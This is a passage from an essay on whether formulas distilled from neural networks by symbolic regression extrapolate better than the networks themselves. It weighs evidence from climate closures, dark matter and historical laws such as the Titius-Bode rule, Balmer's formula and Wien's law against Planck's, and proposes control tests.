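The formula's advantage was clearer in Tan and colleagues' work on the Lorenz system. They simulated one long trajectory, trained on the first half and tested on the second. At each moment, the data consisted of ten measurements, each a random weighted sum of the system's three variables. The network compressed these to three numbers and predicted how fast they would change. PySR then turned the central part of the network into three equations that used only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

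On the second half of the trajectory, the network's mean squared error was 8.2 and the equations' was 15.7, both tiny compared with the data's variance of about 8,600. Training the rest of the network further while keeping the equations fixed lowered the equations' error to 12.7. But on 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the equations did substantially better than the network, with or without the extra training.

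Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted the single trajectory. But its error was no higher on the second half than on the first, which doesn't fit well with overfitting. Perhaps the difference comes from where the new trajectories start. A Lorenz trajectory soon settles into a butterfly-shaped region and stays there, so the training data include almost nothing outside it. A random starting point may well lie outside that region, where a ReLU network can only extrapolate in straight lines.

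The equations had an advantage there because the true Lorenz equations also need only addition, subtraction and multiplication, but the search still didn't recover them. The true equations never multiply more than two variables together, and rotating, stretching or shifting the coordinates can't change that. Two of the three distilled equations contain products of three variables, so their functional form is, strictly speaking, wrong, even though they outperformed the network.

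In another of the team's experiments, a network extrapolated without help from a distilled formula. It had to predict the rest of a fading oscillation from ten data points in roughly the first third. An ordinary network failed, but one with the same design succeeded because the team also penalised it for violating the oscillator's equation at 30 points in time spread over the whole time span. The formula distilled from this network had the right form, with a frequency of 19.6 instead of 19.9. But the search for that formula used the network's outputs from the whole time span, so the network had already extrapolated before the formula was found.

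### Oceans and clouds

A climate model divides the ocean into cells and can't represent eddies smaller than a cell. It needs a rule, called a closure or parameterization, that estimates their effect from the larger flow. To learn such a rule, researchers run a much finer simulation, blur it with a filter, and calculate what the coarse model is missing.

In 2020, Laure Zanna and Thomas Bolton built an equation for the missing effect from a small number of terms picked from a library, as *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025) describes. They compared the equation with an older formula derived by hand and with a neural network that was trained on the same data and had some physics built in. They reported that the network was more stable and performed better than the equation when run inside an ocean model. The equation also depended on the library, and *Discovering Causal Relations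 and Equations from Data* (2023) notes that searching a more expressive library takes more computation.

A later comparison found the opposite. *Benchmarking of machine learning ocean subgrid parameterizations in an idealized model* (Ross, Li and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 148 closures on 19 measures while each ran inside a simplified ocean model. Neural networks did well with some filters but were "not robust to distribution shift". A formula from the team's own new search method was more robust. The review *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) says that a turbulence formula found by the same kind of search performed as well as deep networks on the training domain and generalized better.

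The Zanna Research Team, which ran the benchmark, says in a summary that the choice of filter was critical. The filter also determines what the coarse model is missing, so choosing it partly defines the quantity that the formula has to predict, much as the smoothing did for dark matter. It is hard to say what a true law of such a quantity would be.

None of these formulas came from a network. *Robust Ocean Subgrid-Scale Parameterizations Using Fourier Neural Operators* (2023) used a similar benchmark, included a formula obtained by "symbolic regression on raw data" among its baselines, and identified a newer type of network as the most promising model. *Generalizable neural-network parameterization of mesoscale eddies in idealized and global ocean models* (2025) also presents a network as a closure that carries over to new conditions. The formula in the benchmark by Ross and colleagues beat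 the networks of its time, but better networks may not share their weakness.

In 2024, Arthur Grundner and colleagues also searched for a cloud-cover formula directly in simulation data. They reported that it transferred better than other schemes to a reconstruction of real weather, but only after they fine-tuned it to the new data. The 2024 review lists "potentially better generalization to other climates" among the advantages of equations. The word "potentially" seems right, because the climates that matter most are warmer than any in the measurements.

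### A contest that formulas mostly failed

In these studies, the researchers chose their own tests. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of a 2022 competition in which the organisers chose the test and the entrants didn't know what data to expect. Nine search programs reached the main rounds, including PySR and a version of the equation learner.

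For the extrapolation task, the programs received noisy data with x between −15 and 15, and the organisers tested their formulas between 15 and 40. The true function was

f(x) = erf(0.22x) + 0.17 sin(5.5x)

The first term is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and the second adds a small ripple. Most of the formulas did poorly, often with a negative R² (worse than always predicting the average) even at the lowest noise level.

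That sounds worse than it is, because beyond x = 15 the S-shaped curve is practically flat at 1 and only the ripple is left to predict. A formula with a perfect S-curve and no ripple would have an R² of about 0.98 inside the training range (ignoring noise) and about 0 outside it. If it levelled off at 1.05 instead of 1, its R² outside would be about −0.17. The ripple was also hard to find, because its standard deviation is 0.12, compared with about 0.20 for the noise even in the easiest version.

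The organisers report that one program's best formula closely followed the noiseless curve, another's reproduced the S-curve without the ripple, and a third's went badly wrong outside the range. They note that no program could be expected to choose correctly among formulas that fit the training data equally well. They also stress that none found a good solution even inside the range.

The contest included no ordinary neural network, so we can't tell from it whether networks would have done worse. A tanh network would probably have levelled off near 1 and scored around zero, better than many of the formulas. Elsewhere in their paper, de Franca and colleagues cite a study of plastic extrusion by Roland and colleagues as evidence that formulas extrapolate better than networks.

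### The figures side by side

The table below covers formulas that researchers distilled from a network and compared with it. It includes the dark-matter test and Eshbaugh's test on California housing. The error on familiar data comes before each arrow, and the error on new data comes after it. Only the four rows on matter density report errors in the same units.

| What was new in the test | Network's error | Formula's error | Formula refitted to new data? |
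|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter: densest fifth of halos | 0.063 → 0.142 | 0.081 → 0.089 | No |
| Housing: highest-income tenth | 0.519 → 0.927 | 0.718 → 0.841 | No |
| Matter density: other gravity programs | 6.4% → about 7% | 6.7% → about 8% | No |
| Matter density: programs with gas | 6.4% → about 7% | 6.7% → about 7% | No |
| Matter density: other way of finding halos | 6.4% → 8.8% | 6.7% → 9.2% | No |
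| Matter density: galaxies | 6.4% → biased in all six sets | 6.7% → 4.1% to 16.2% | Yes, one constant per set |
| Lorenz system: 200 new trajectories | 8.2 → higher than the formula's | 15.7 → lower than the network's | No |

The network was more accurate on familiar data in every row. On new data, the formula was clearly ahead only where the network's accuracy collapsed. Where the network stayed accurate, as it did for halos from other programs, the formula did about equally well. We would expect this pattern if the formula's lead mostly reflects how badly the network extrapolates. The results are also compatible with some of the formulas being true laws, but the housing formula is certainly not one, and two of the Lorenz equations have the wrong form.

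Seven rows from four projects are a small sample, and the projects aren't fully independent, since Miles Cranmer worked on both the dark-matter and the Lorenz experiments. The sample is probably also biased, because a formula that extrapolates better than its network makes a good paper. If the formula extrapolates worse, the researchers can publish the network alone or leave out the comparison. Suppose that formulas extrapolate better in half of all such comparisons, and that researchers publish 90% of those comparisons but only 30% of the rest. Then 75% of the published comparisons will favour the formula.

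Choices within a project can have the same effect. Shao and colleagues tried several candidate equations on a test set before choosing. Their abstract highlights both the galaxies, where the equations did better than the network, and the halos, where they didn't, so readers can see the difference. If a team tested five kinds of new data and reported only the best result, readers wouldn't know about the other four.

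The 2022 contest was less exposed to this problem, because the organisers fixed the task in advance and published the results however they turned out. It produced some of the worst extrapolation by formulas in these studies, though on a function that was unusually hard to find.

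## False formulas that extrapolated well and true ones that seemed to fail

The oldest distilled formulas are only a few years old, so most haven't yet been shown to be true or false. Physicists have extrapolated short formulas for centuries, and in many of those cases we now know whether the formula was true. They made the same inference without neural networks. A formula fitted the data in one range, predicted well or badly in another, and people concluded from this that it was true or false.

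### A rule for the distances of the planets

In 1772, the German astronomer Johann Bode added a rule by Johann Titius to his introduction to astronomy, as *John Couch Adams* (2020) recounts. It gives a planet's distance from the Sun in astronomical units:

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

Venus has n = 0, the Earth n = 1 and Mars n = 2. Jupiter has n = 4, because astronomers knew of nothing at n = 3. Mercury needs n = −∞, which makes the second term zero, because the natural choice, n = −1, would put it much too far out, at 0.55. Most of the actual distances below come from *A primer on Fourier Series* (2025).

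| Body | Discovered | n | Rule | Actual distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Before 1772 | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.39 | 3% |
| Venus | Before 1772 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 3% |
| Earth | | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mars | Before 1772 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | 5% |
| Jupiter | Before 1772 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0% |
| Saturn | Before 1772 | 5 | 10.0 | 9.54 | 5% |
| Uranus | 1781 | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 2% |
| Ceres | 1801 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1% |
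| Neptune | 1846 | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 | 29% |

William Herschel discovered Uranus more or less by chance, at twice Saturn's distance from the Sun (a mean of 19.19 AU, according to NASA). The Titius-Bode rule's error for Uranus was slightly smaller than its average error for the six planets Titius and Bode knew. The dark-matter formula did worse by this measure, because its error rose slightly on the withheld halos.

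The gap at n = 3 now looked like a prediction, and a group of astronomers planned a search for the missing planet. According to *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021), Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres while they were still organising. After these two successes, people began to call the rule a law. Neptune was discovered later, almost 9 AU closer to the Sun than the rule predicts.

Before Neptune was discovered, the evidence for the rule seemed strong. Each planet known in 1772 was between 1.4 and 3.4 times as far from the Sun as the one before it. If the next planet was equally likely to be anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, a guess had about a one in twenty chance of landing as close to Uranus as the rule did. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, passing a test that hard raised the probability of a law from 20% to 82%. A similar calculation for Ceres, with the gap between Mars and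 Jupiter as the range, would raise it above 99%.

The calculation wrongly treats every false rule as a random guess. Doubling Saturn's distance gives 19.1 AU, which is closer to Uranus's actual distance than the rule's prediction is. The geometric mean of Mars's and Jupiter's distances is √(1.52 × 5.2), or 2.8 AU, which predicts a planet between them. Many false rules that spaced the planets fairly regularly would therefore have passed both tests.

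Planets tend to be regularly spaced. Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, placed nine planets at random between 0.2 and 50 AU and discarded any system with two planets too close together to be stable. They measured closeness in Hill radii, where a planet's Hill radius is roughly the distance within which its gravity outweighs the Sun's pull. They then fitted a formula of the form a + bcⁱ to 4,096 surviving systems for each version of the stability condition. The formula generally fitted the random systems about as well as it fits the solar system.

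Our solar system did fit better once Hayes and Tremaine allowed every system one gap and up to three ignored planets. But they think this comparison was unfair, because astronomers had made those exceptions to rescue the rule in our system. They quote the statistician Bradley Efron, who wrote that fitting such a curve to ten points with three exceptions "brings one to the far edge of the known world".

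### Planets around other stars

Astronomers could test the rule again when they began finding planets around other stars. Bovaird and Lineweaver (2013), in *Exoplanet Predictions Based on the Generalised Titius-Bode Relation*, used a version with two constants per system, in which each planet's orbital period is a fixed multiple of the previous one. Of the 31 systems that seemed least likely to have undiscovered planets, 29 fitted this version about as well as the solar system does, or better.

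They then predicted 141 new planets in 68 systems, with 73 in gaps between known planets and 68 beyond the outermost one. They also tested the method on our own solar system by removing each possible pair of planets in turn, and it restored the complete system only 38% of the time.

Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, looked for 97 of these planets in data from the Kepler space telescope. They found five, plus one that the rule hadn't predicted. Kepler detects a planet only if it passes in front of its star and blocks enough light, so it would have missed most of the 97 even if they existed. Allowing for this, Huang and Bakos expected to find about 15.

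Whether this is a clear failure depends on how common very small planets are. Under another assumption they tried, the expected number was 10. If the detections are independent, the chance of finding five or fewer is about 0.3% when 15 are expected and about 7% when 10 are. For the planets beyond the outermost known one, which are the real extrapolations, they expected about four and found two. A shortfall like that would happen by chance about one time in five.

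The ratios between neighbouring planets' orbital periods are better evidence against the predictions. Huang and Bakos looked at these ratios in systems that already fitted the rule. Adding the predicted planets to the other systems should have produced similar ratios, but it produced too many near 3:2 and too few near 2:1. The probability of so large a difference by chance was 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

The rule still has defenders. *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023) calls it the best two-constant description of planetary spacing. That may well be right, but describing the spacing of known planets is much easier than predicting a missing one.

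### Balmer's formula for hydrogen

Hydrogen gas gives off light at certain sharp wavelengths, called lines. In 1885, the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, reported a formula for the four lines whose wavelengths he knew:

λ = h × m²/(m² − 4), with m = 3, 4, 5, 6

The constant h is 3,645.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The largest error was about one part in 40,000.

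For m = 7, Balmer's formula gives a wavelength of 3,969.65 ångströms. He knew of no such line and thought the formula might not hold generally. A colleague, Eduard Hagenbach, told him that others had already measured this line and several more in the ultraviolet, some of them in the light of white stars. The formula matched the lines up to m = 11 to within one part in a thousand. Brackett (1922) reports in *Visible and Infra-Red Radiation of Hydrogen* that Wood had extended the series to its twentieth term.

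Nobody could explain the formula at first. Physicists had expected something like the simple ratios of musical harmonics, and *Johann Jakob Balmer* (Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, 2008) describes them as bewildered about what mechanism could produce such lines. Bohr (1913) explained the formula 28 years later in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, by proposing an atom whose electron can occupy only certain orbits. Each line in Balmer's series comes from an electron falling from orbit m to the second orbit.

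In 1885, Balmer's formula had no more theory behind it than the Titius-Bode rule. But its errors on the original data were about a thousand times smaller, it had one constant, and it needed no exceptions. A rule that captured only a general regularity would be very unlikely to match five more spectral lines that closely.

Even so, Balmer's own extension of the formula failed. He suspected that the 4 was a special case of n², which would make the general formula h × m²/(m² − n²), and he calculated other series with the same h. For n = 4 and m = 5, this formula gives a wavelength of 1.01 micrometres, but Brackett measured the line at 4.05 micrometres, four times as long. The biographical dictionary still credits Balmer with anticipating the series that physicists later found.

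The correct general formula has an extra factor of n²/4, which equals 1 when n is 2. All of Balmer's data had n = 2, so he could not have noticed the factor. His formula was therefore correct for new values of m only when n was still 2.

### Wien's formula and Planck's

A black body is an object that absorbs all the radiation falling on it. When heated, it glows with a spectrum that depends only on its temperature. In 1896, Wilhelm Wien proposed a formula for the intensity E at wavelength λ and absolute temperature T:

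E = Cλ⁻⁵ e^(−c/λT)

Unlike Balmer, Wien had a theoretical argument for his formula. Max Planck then derived it from electromagnetic theory and later admitted having said that it "must be necessarily true". Measurements at short wavelengths agreed with it.

The first problem was in the constant c. When Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim fitted the formula separately at each wavelength, c rose from 13,900 at 1.2 micrometres to 16,400 at 5 micrometres. At 12.3 micrometres, they needed values from 14,200 to 24,000 as the temperature increased. Having to change a constant from one part of the data to the next is a sign that the formula has the wrong form.

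Rubens and Kurlbaum (1901) went much further in *On the Heat-Radiation of Long Wave-Length Emitted by Black Bodies*. They reflected the radiation repeatedly off crystals of fluorite or rock salt, which left almost only long wavelengths, up to 51.2 micrometres. They heated their black bodies to about 1,500°C. At high temperatures, the measured intensity rose linearly with temperature, while Wien's formula predicts that it levels off.

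Planck had just found a formula that doesn't:

E = Cλ⁻⁵ / (e^(c/λT) − 1)

Planck's formula differs from Wien's only by the −1. Wien's intensity is 1 − e^(−c/λT) times Planck's, so the two are practically the same when λT is small. With the modern value of c, about 14,388 micrometre-kelvins, they differ by less than one part in a million for orange light at 1,700 kelvins. At 51.2 micrometres and the highest temperature in the rock-salt experiment, Wien's formula gives only 15% of Planck's intensity. With only visible-light measurements, a preference for short formulas would favour Wien's, since the −1 lengthens the formula and hardly improves the fit.

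Planck's own search had something in common with symbolic regression. In *On an Improvement of Wien's Equation for the Spectrum* (Planck, 1900), he describes constructing "completely arbitrary expressions" for the entropy S of an oscillator with energy U, subject to the requirements of thermodynamics and electromagnetism. Wien's formula corresponds to d²S/dU² = constant/U. Planck chose

d²S/dU² = α / [U(β + U)]

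which is nearly as simple and reduces to Wien's expression when U is small. Two months later, in *On the Theory of the Energy Distribution Law of the Normal Spectrum* (Planck, 1900), he explained that he valued the new formula mainly for its simple structure, and less for its agreement with the few numbers he had at first.

Planck was right not to rely on the agreement alone. Rubens and Kurlbaum compared five formulas and ruled out three, but both Planck's and an empirical formula by Lummer and Eugen Jahnke fitted. The Lummer–Jahnke formula had e^(−c/(λT)^1.3) in place of e^(−c/λT), with the powers of λ and T adjusted to suit. Measurements at long wavelengths couldn't distinguish the two formulas, but they differ clearly at short wavelengths. If you match them at the peak of the spectrum, the Lummer–Jahnke formula gives an intensity more than 30 times too weak at a fifth of the peak's wavelength.

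### Uranus and Mercury

By the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers calculated with Newton's law. Perhaps the law was slightly wrong so far from the Sun, or perhaps an unknown body was pulling on the planet. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each assumed that the law was right and worked out where the body must be. In 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune within 1° of the position Le Verrier predicted, on the night he received the letter asking him to look. The Titius-Bode rule also played an important part in the discovery, according to Bovaird and Lineweaver, although the rule is false and gives a badly wrong distance for Neptune.

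Newton's law had seemed to fail for Uranus because the list of known bodies was incomplete. In 1859, Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The long axis of its orbit turns slowly, and the pull of the known planets didn't account for all of the turning. The unexplained part is 43 arcseconds per century by modern figures, less than a ten-millionth of the angle Mercury travels around the Sun in that time.

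Le Verrier again suggested unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades without finding enough of it. In 1915, Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, adds a turn of

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

radians per orbit. Here M is the Sun's mass, c is now the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds per century, with no constant left to adjust.

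In both cases, a planet's motion differed from what Newton's law predicted given the known bodies. Astronomers could not tell from the size of the discrepancy whether to add a planet or replace the law. They found out by looking for the planet and, in Mercury's case, by also testing a new law that made other predictions.

### The same choice in galaxies

Astronomers still face this choice with stars in the outskirts of galaxies. Newton's law gives a circular orbit a speed of √(GM/r), where M is the mass within radius r. Far from the centre, the visible mass barely grows with r, so speeds should fall with distance, but they often stay roughly constant.

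Most physicists add an input, dark matter. The main alternative, Milgrom's MOND (modified Newtonian dynamics), changes the formula. It relates g_bar, the acceleration that Newton's law predicts from the visible stars and gas, to g_obs, the acceleration that the observed motion requires. g_obs equals g_bar when accelerations are large and √(g₀ × g_bar) when they are small, where g₀ is about 10⁻¹⁰ m/s². Substituting GM/r² for g_bar and v²/r for g_obs gives v⁴ = g₀GM at low accelerations, so the speed v does not depend on the distance r.

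The solar-system team's claim that its distilled law should hold for galaxies therefore needs a qualification. The law can work there if the inputs include dark matter, but a catalogue of visible objects doesn't show how much dark matter there is.

MOND makes a definite prediction about functional form, which a formula search might be able to test. In *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023) fitted every formula of up to nine nodes that their operators allowed, about 22 million in all, to 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies. They ranked the formulas by description length.

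They also ran the same search on measurements simulated from a known MOND formula, x/(1 − exp(−√(x/g₀))), with the same range and uncertainties as the real data. The table compares this formula with the winner of each search. Here x is g_bar in units of 10⁻¹⁰ m/s². Only differences between lengths for the same data matter.

| Data | Formula | Length in nats | For very large x | For very small x |
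|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Winner: 0.84 × (abs(x − 0.02)^0.38 + x) | −1250.6 | 0.84x | Constant |
| Real | MOND formula | −1192.7 | x | √(g₀x) |
| Simulated | Winner: 0.0091 + 0.63x + √x | −2027.4 | 0.63x | Constant |
| Simulated | MOND formula (true) | −2021.1 | x | √(g₀x) |

On the simulated data, fifteen formulas ranked above the true one because they had shorter descriptions. The top-ranked formula behaves wrongly at both very low and very high accelerations. It is only about 4% too strong at the lowest acceleration in the data, but ten times too strong at an acceleration ten thousand times lower.

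The slopes show the same problem. On a logarithmic plot, MOND's curve should have a slope of ½ at low accelerations. The ten best formulas for the simulated data all had a slope of about ½ at the lower edge of the data, but only two kept it at all lower accelerations. A formula could therefore match the true law's slope at the edge of the data and still depart from it beyond that edge.

A second simulation used a more complicated version of MOND, in which the gravity of surrounding galaxies also matters. The true formula has 59 nodes, but the winning formula had only nine, fitted about equally well and was 130 nats shorter. A search that penalises length has practically no chance of recovering a true law this complicated from such data.

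On the real data, the winner beat the MOND formula by 58 nats, compared with 6 on the simulated data. The larger margin could count against MOND, but the winner has a sharp kink at x = 0.02, which Desmond and colleagues attribute to the limit of nine nodes. They also treated all the measurements as independent, although measurements from the same galaxy share some of their errors, so the data probably contain less information than a 58-nat margin implies.

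They conclude that these data "can neither demonstrate nor rule out law-like gravitational behaviour". They recommend extending the data to higher accelerations with galaxy clusters, and to lower ones by measuring how galaxies slightly bend the light from more distant galaxies. Desmond reports that such measurements show the relation continuing to much lower accelerations, but he still thinks better measurements are needed to determine its functional form.

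### Laws that hold within a domain

When Wien's formula failed, Planck wrote that it had at most "the character of a limiting case", rather than calling it false. He attributed its simple form to the restriction to short wavelengths and low temperatures. Newton's law is similarly a limiting case of general relativity, for weak gravity and low speeds. Both formulas are still used.

The limit of such a domain depends on how much error you can accept. Wien's formula falls short of Planck's by a fraction e^(−c/λT), which reaches 1% when λT is about 3,100 micrometre-kelvins. At 1,500°C, that is a wavelength of 1.8 micrometres. If you can accept a 10% error, the limit is about 3.5 micrometres. But this calculation requires Planck's formula, which nobody had before October 1900.

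Without a successor theory, physicists have to find where a formula stops working by extrapolating. A successful prediction shows that the formula holds to a certain accuracy at that point, but the next prediction may still fail. The Titius-Bode law, for example, fit Uranus but not Neptune. A failure shows that either the formula's limit is nearby or an input is missing. Fitting the constants separately in different parts of the range can give an earlier warning. Wien's c, for example, drifted at wavelengths where his formula still worked fairly well.

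Almost any failed formula would count as a law if it only had to work within a limited domain. The Titius-Bode rule, for example, would be a law that holds out to Uranus. Wien's formula has a stronger claim because it becomes more and more exact as λT decreases. The Titius-Bode rule's errors don't shrink towards zero in any direction, and it is 5% off for Mars, in the middle of its supposed domain. It also covers only one short list of planets, whereas Newton's law, at the accuracy of nineteenth-century measurements, worked for moons, comets and a planet that nobody had yet seen.

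## Tests that could tell the explanations apart

Balmer's formula and the Titius-Bode rule both passed their first tests on new data, and only further testing distinguished them. A distilled formula that has beaten its network on one held-out dataset also needs further testing. Repeating the same test would add little, because every explanation of the formula's success predicts that it will win again. The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if researchers changed something in the experiment.

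### Six controls

| Control | If the formula is a true law | If the network extrapolates badly | If short formulas generally do well | If the operators, inputs or built-in physics decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deliberately false short formula on the same hold-out | Its error rises much more than the distilled formula's | It beats the network too | It does about as well as the distilled formula | It does well if it uses the same inputs |
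| A network given the right input functions | The gap closes only if the inputs contain the law | The gap closes once only a straight line is left to learn | A gap remains | The gap closes |
| Symbolic regression on the raw data, without a network | Same form, if the search is feasible | Any decent formula beats the network | Another short formula does about as well | Same form if the operators decided it, failure if the network's structure did |
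| A changed operator set | Same form, as long as the operators can still express it | The form may change, but it still beats the network | Another short form does about as well | Both the form and its extrapolation change |
| Several hold-out regions | Small error in all of them | A large lead only where the network fails | Good near the training range, worse farther out | Good only where the operators happen to suit the data |
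| New conditions or interventions | The form survives without special adjustments | The formula may fail, though perhaps by less than the network | The formula fails or needs refitting | The supplied part holds, the fitted part may not |

Several columns can come true at once, because a formula can be short, true and up against a bad network.

Testing false formulas comes closest to measuring P(success if not law), the number at the centre of the dispute. Researchers could fit twenty of them, each with as many constants as the distilled formula and about the same training error, and count how many keep a small error on the hold-out. Candidates that the search rejected are a convenient source. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the probability of a law rises from 20% to 82% if one of the twenty passes, but only to 27% if twelve do. Some false formulas will pass because they closely approximate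 the truth in the hold-out region. They should be counted too, because the test can't distinguish them from a law.

Whether extra inputs help a network extrapolate depends on which inputs they are. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the function 1/r², some of which first computed r exactly. These networks were as accurate at new angles as on familiar data, but at new distances their error was twice that of ordinary networks. Computing r removes direction from the problem, but the network still has to learn how the function changes with distance. In the earlier experiment with simulated stars, the extra input was practically the law itself. A researcher could add inputs in steps, such as r, then 1/r, then 1/r², and note when the network starts to extrapolate well. If that happens only once it receives 1/r², then the formula's advantage came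 from having that function available, and a network given the same function has the same advantage.

A network with a suitable activation function can still extrapolate poorly. For the function sin(x² + y²), Rocha and colleagues found that networks with sine activations fitted the training data far better than ReLU networks did, but the sine networks' errors at new distances were still between 1.10 and 1.31. Predicting zero everywhere would have given smaller errors, because the function stays between −1 and 1.

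A direct search on the raw data is informative mainly when it succeeds, because finding the same formula shows that the network's built-in physics wasn't necessary. A failure, such as the one with the six simulated bodies, may only mean that the problem was too large to search without a network.

Changing the operators can produce a very clear result when the data contain no noise. On the same sine problem, a systematic search with sine among its operators recovered sin(x² + y²) almost to the limit of the computer's precision, and the runner-up's error was about thirty orders of magnitude larger. Without sine, the best candidates all fitted poorly and were within 4% of each other. The ranking alone did not reveal the problem, because the top formula, though wrong, led by 64 nats in description length, well above the 27 that the team required for a clear win. Only the size of the remaining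 error showed that something was missing, and noisy data could hide that.

Several hold-outs are better than one because a formula can pass some and fail others. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* describes a network for magnetic systems and tests its formulas on three artificial families of configurations. For one task, a simple polynomial for the boundary between two phases worked perfectly on all three families. For another, none of the formulas with the best trade-offs between accuracy and complexity was at once simple, accurate on familiar data and reliable on all three families.

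The hold-outs also need to differ from the training data in a way that affects the answer. At 56% of the distant test points in the sine problem, x² + y² differed from a value in the training range by a whole number of periods, so anyone who knew the formula could get the answers there from the training range.

The hardest test is to apply the formula under new conditions, but researchers can weaken it by refitting the constants. A formula that needs new constants in every simulation may still have the right form, but its constants then depend on something the formula leaves out. Researchers should therefore decide before the test which constants may change and, ideally, specify how they may change.

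### The controls missing for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues did not complete any of the six controls for their dark-matter formula.

| Control | What the team did with the halos | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| False short formula | Reported the hand-designed formula's error for all halos together | Fit it to halos with δ below 1 and test it on the rest |
| Right inputs for the network | Nothing | Add the total mass within 20 units as an input |
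| Search without a network | Nothing (the direct search used simulated particles) | Search with the total mass inside several radii as inputs |
| Changed operators | Used one operator set, with and without masses as inputs | Remove powers in one search and if-then in another |
| Several hold-outs | Withheld only halos with δ above 1 | Also withhold the heaviest halos |
| New conditions | Used one simulation at one time | Use other Quijote simulations and earlier times |

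Withholding the heaviest halos would be a much better test than withholding the densest surroundings, because the two formulas disagree about heavy halos. The hand-designed formula multiplies the surrounding mass by 0.0529 + 0.000927M, where M is the central halo's mass. The distilled formula divides it by 3.80 + 0.0809M. If both fits use the same units, then as M goes from 10 to 100, the coefficient on the surrounding mass rises by a factor of 2.3 in the first formula and falls by a factor of 2.6 in the second. At most one of the formulas is therefore likely to predict such halos well.

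The team could also change the smoothing radius, since they chose it. If the formula mostly reproduces the definition of δ, halving the radius and refitting should halve the distance at which neighbours stop affecting the result, from 0.071 to about 0.035 in the formula's units. Any part of the formula that stayed the same would be a better candidate for a discovery.

A thought experiment is enough to test the version without masses. Suppose someone paused the simulation and doubled every halo's velocity. At that moment δ would be unchanged, because no matter would have moved, but the formula's predictions would change, because it uses relative speeds as a stand-in for mass. The formula therefore fails to predict the effect of an intervention and can't be a law in that sense, however well it extrapolates.

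### Checking for recovery

These controls all test one formula. Kahlmeyer and colleagues propose testing the search method instead, by how often it recovers known formulas. They argue that the method that does this most reliably is the most credible one for finding new laws. One of their reasons for testing on known formulas is that nobody can check an unknown law against the right answer. The other is that distant data can separate some candidates poorly, such as x² and x² + log x. But these two differ greatly at x = 0.1, where the first is 0.01 and the second is −2.29, so a good test uses data from where the candidates disagree, which may not be far away.

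The benchmark ERBench has a secret set of 1,000 formulas. Entrants see only data generated from them, in an order that changes with every request, and get back only overall scores. An entrant's formula g counts as recovering the true formula f if f − g or f/g is constant. The benchmark checks this at 1,000 random points with every input between −100 and 100, whatever range the training data covered. The recovery check is therefore also largely an extrapolation test, but it tolerates almost no error. Such a strict test is possible only because the organisers know the true formula and can evaluate it without noise.

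With default settings, PySR recovered 29% of the formulas. An older evolutionary program, gplearn, recovered 5%, and the other three search programs recovered practically none. Complexity was the main obstacle. On a collection of physics formulas, PySR recovered nearly all the formulas with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13. The dark-matter formula has nine operations, not counting the sum over neighbours, but distillation splits it into a part with five and a part with four, which should make the search considerably easier.

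If a method recovers the true formula, that formula will extrapolate well because it is correct everywhere. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) attributes PySR's stable accuracy outside the training range to its high recovery rate. The dispute is about whether good extrapolation also implies recovery, and that inference did badly in a recent experiment.

Cham, Tama and Wang (2026), in *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, had a language model propose formulas for 109 simulated problems in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. In one version of their method, the median squared error outside the training range was 0.00006 of the data's variance, or a typical error of less than 1% of the standard deviation. But the true formula was among the ten best candidates in only 12 of the 104 problems where the team could check. It was therefore missing from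 the ten best in at least 38 of the 55 problems with the smallest errors.

This is strong evidence against treating a small extrapolation error as proof of a law. Garmaev and colleagues recommend low extrapolation error as a practical proxy for recovery. Some errors in their own tests were far smaller even than this one, and the proxy may work at that level, but researchers rarely get errors that small with real data.

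*Func-JEPA* (2026) found a similar gap between a close match and an exact one. On 50 test functions without noise, a search program called Operon very closely matched both the value and slope of 96% of them but recovered no more than 6% exactly.

The main objection to the recovery criterion is that success on known formulas may not carry over to unknown ones. It doesn't always carry over even from one set of known formulas to another. The network in *Func-JEPA*, which turns samples of a function into a formula, exactly recovered 76% of those 50 functions, but on 24 classic test formulas it came close to only 10, while Operon came close to 20 and PySR to 19. The public part of ERBench also looks rather unlike physics, since about 90% of its 10,000 formulas come from an encyclopedia of integer sequences or a random generator. Kahlmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of problems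 may favour some methods.

Every benchmark problem has a formula to find, so a benchmark can measure how often a method finds a law that exists, but not how likely a law is to exist in a new problem. The dark-matter team tested its method on four simulated force laws, each in two and three dimensions. The kind of network it later used for dark matter led to the right formula in six of these eight cases. (A network with exactly as many message components as the force has dimensions led to it in all eight, and one with no limit on its messages never did.) If this 75% success rate also applied to halos whenever a short law exists, and the chance that one exists were one in three, the chance that the search found it would be 25%.

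### Keeping the rival formulas

If several formulas fit the training data about equally well, a researcher can keep them all and see where their predictions disagree. In one of the population-growth problems that Cham and colleagues studied, the leading formulas' predictions differed by a few millionths of the variance inside the training range and by about a third of the variance just outside it.

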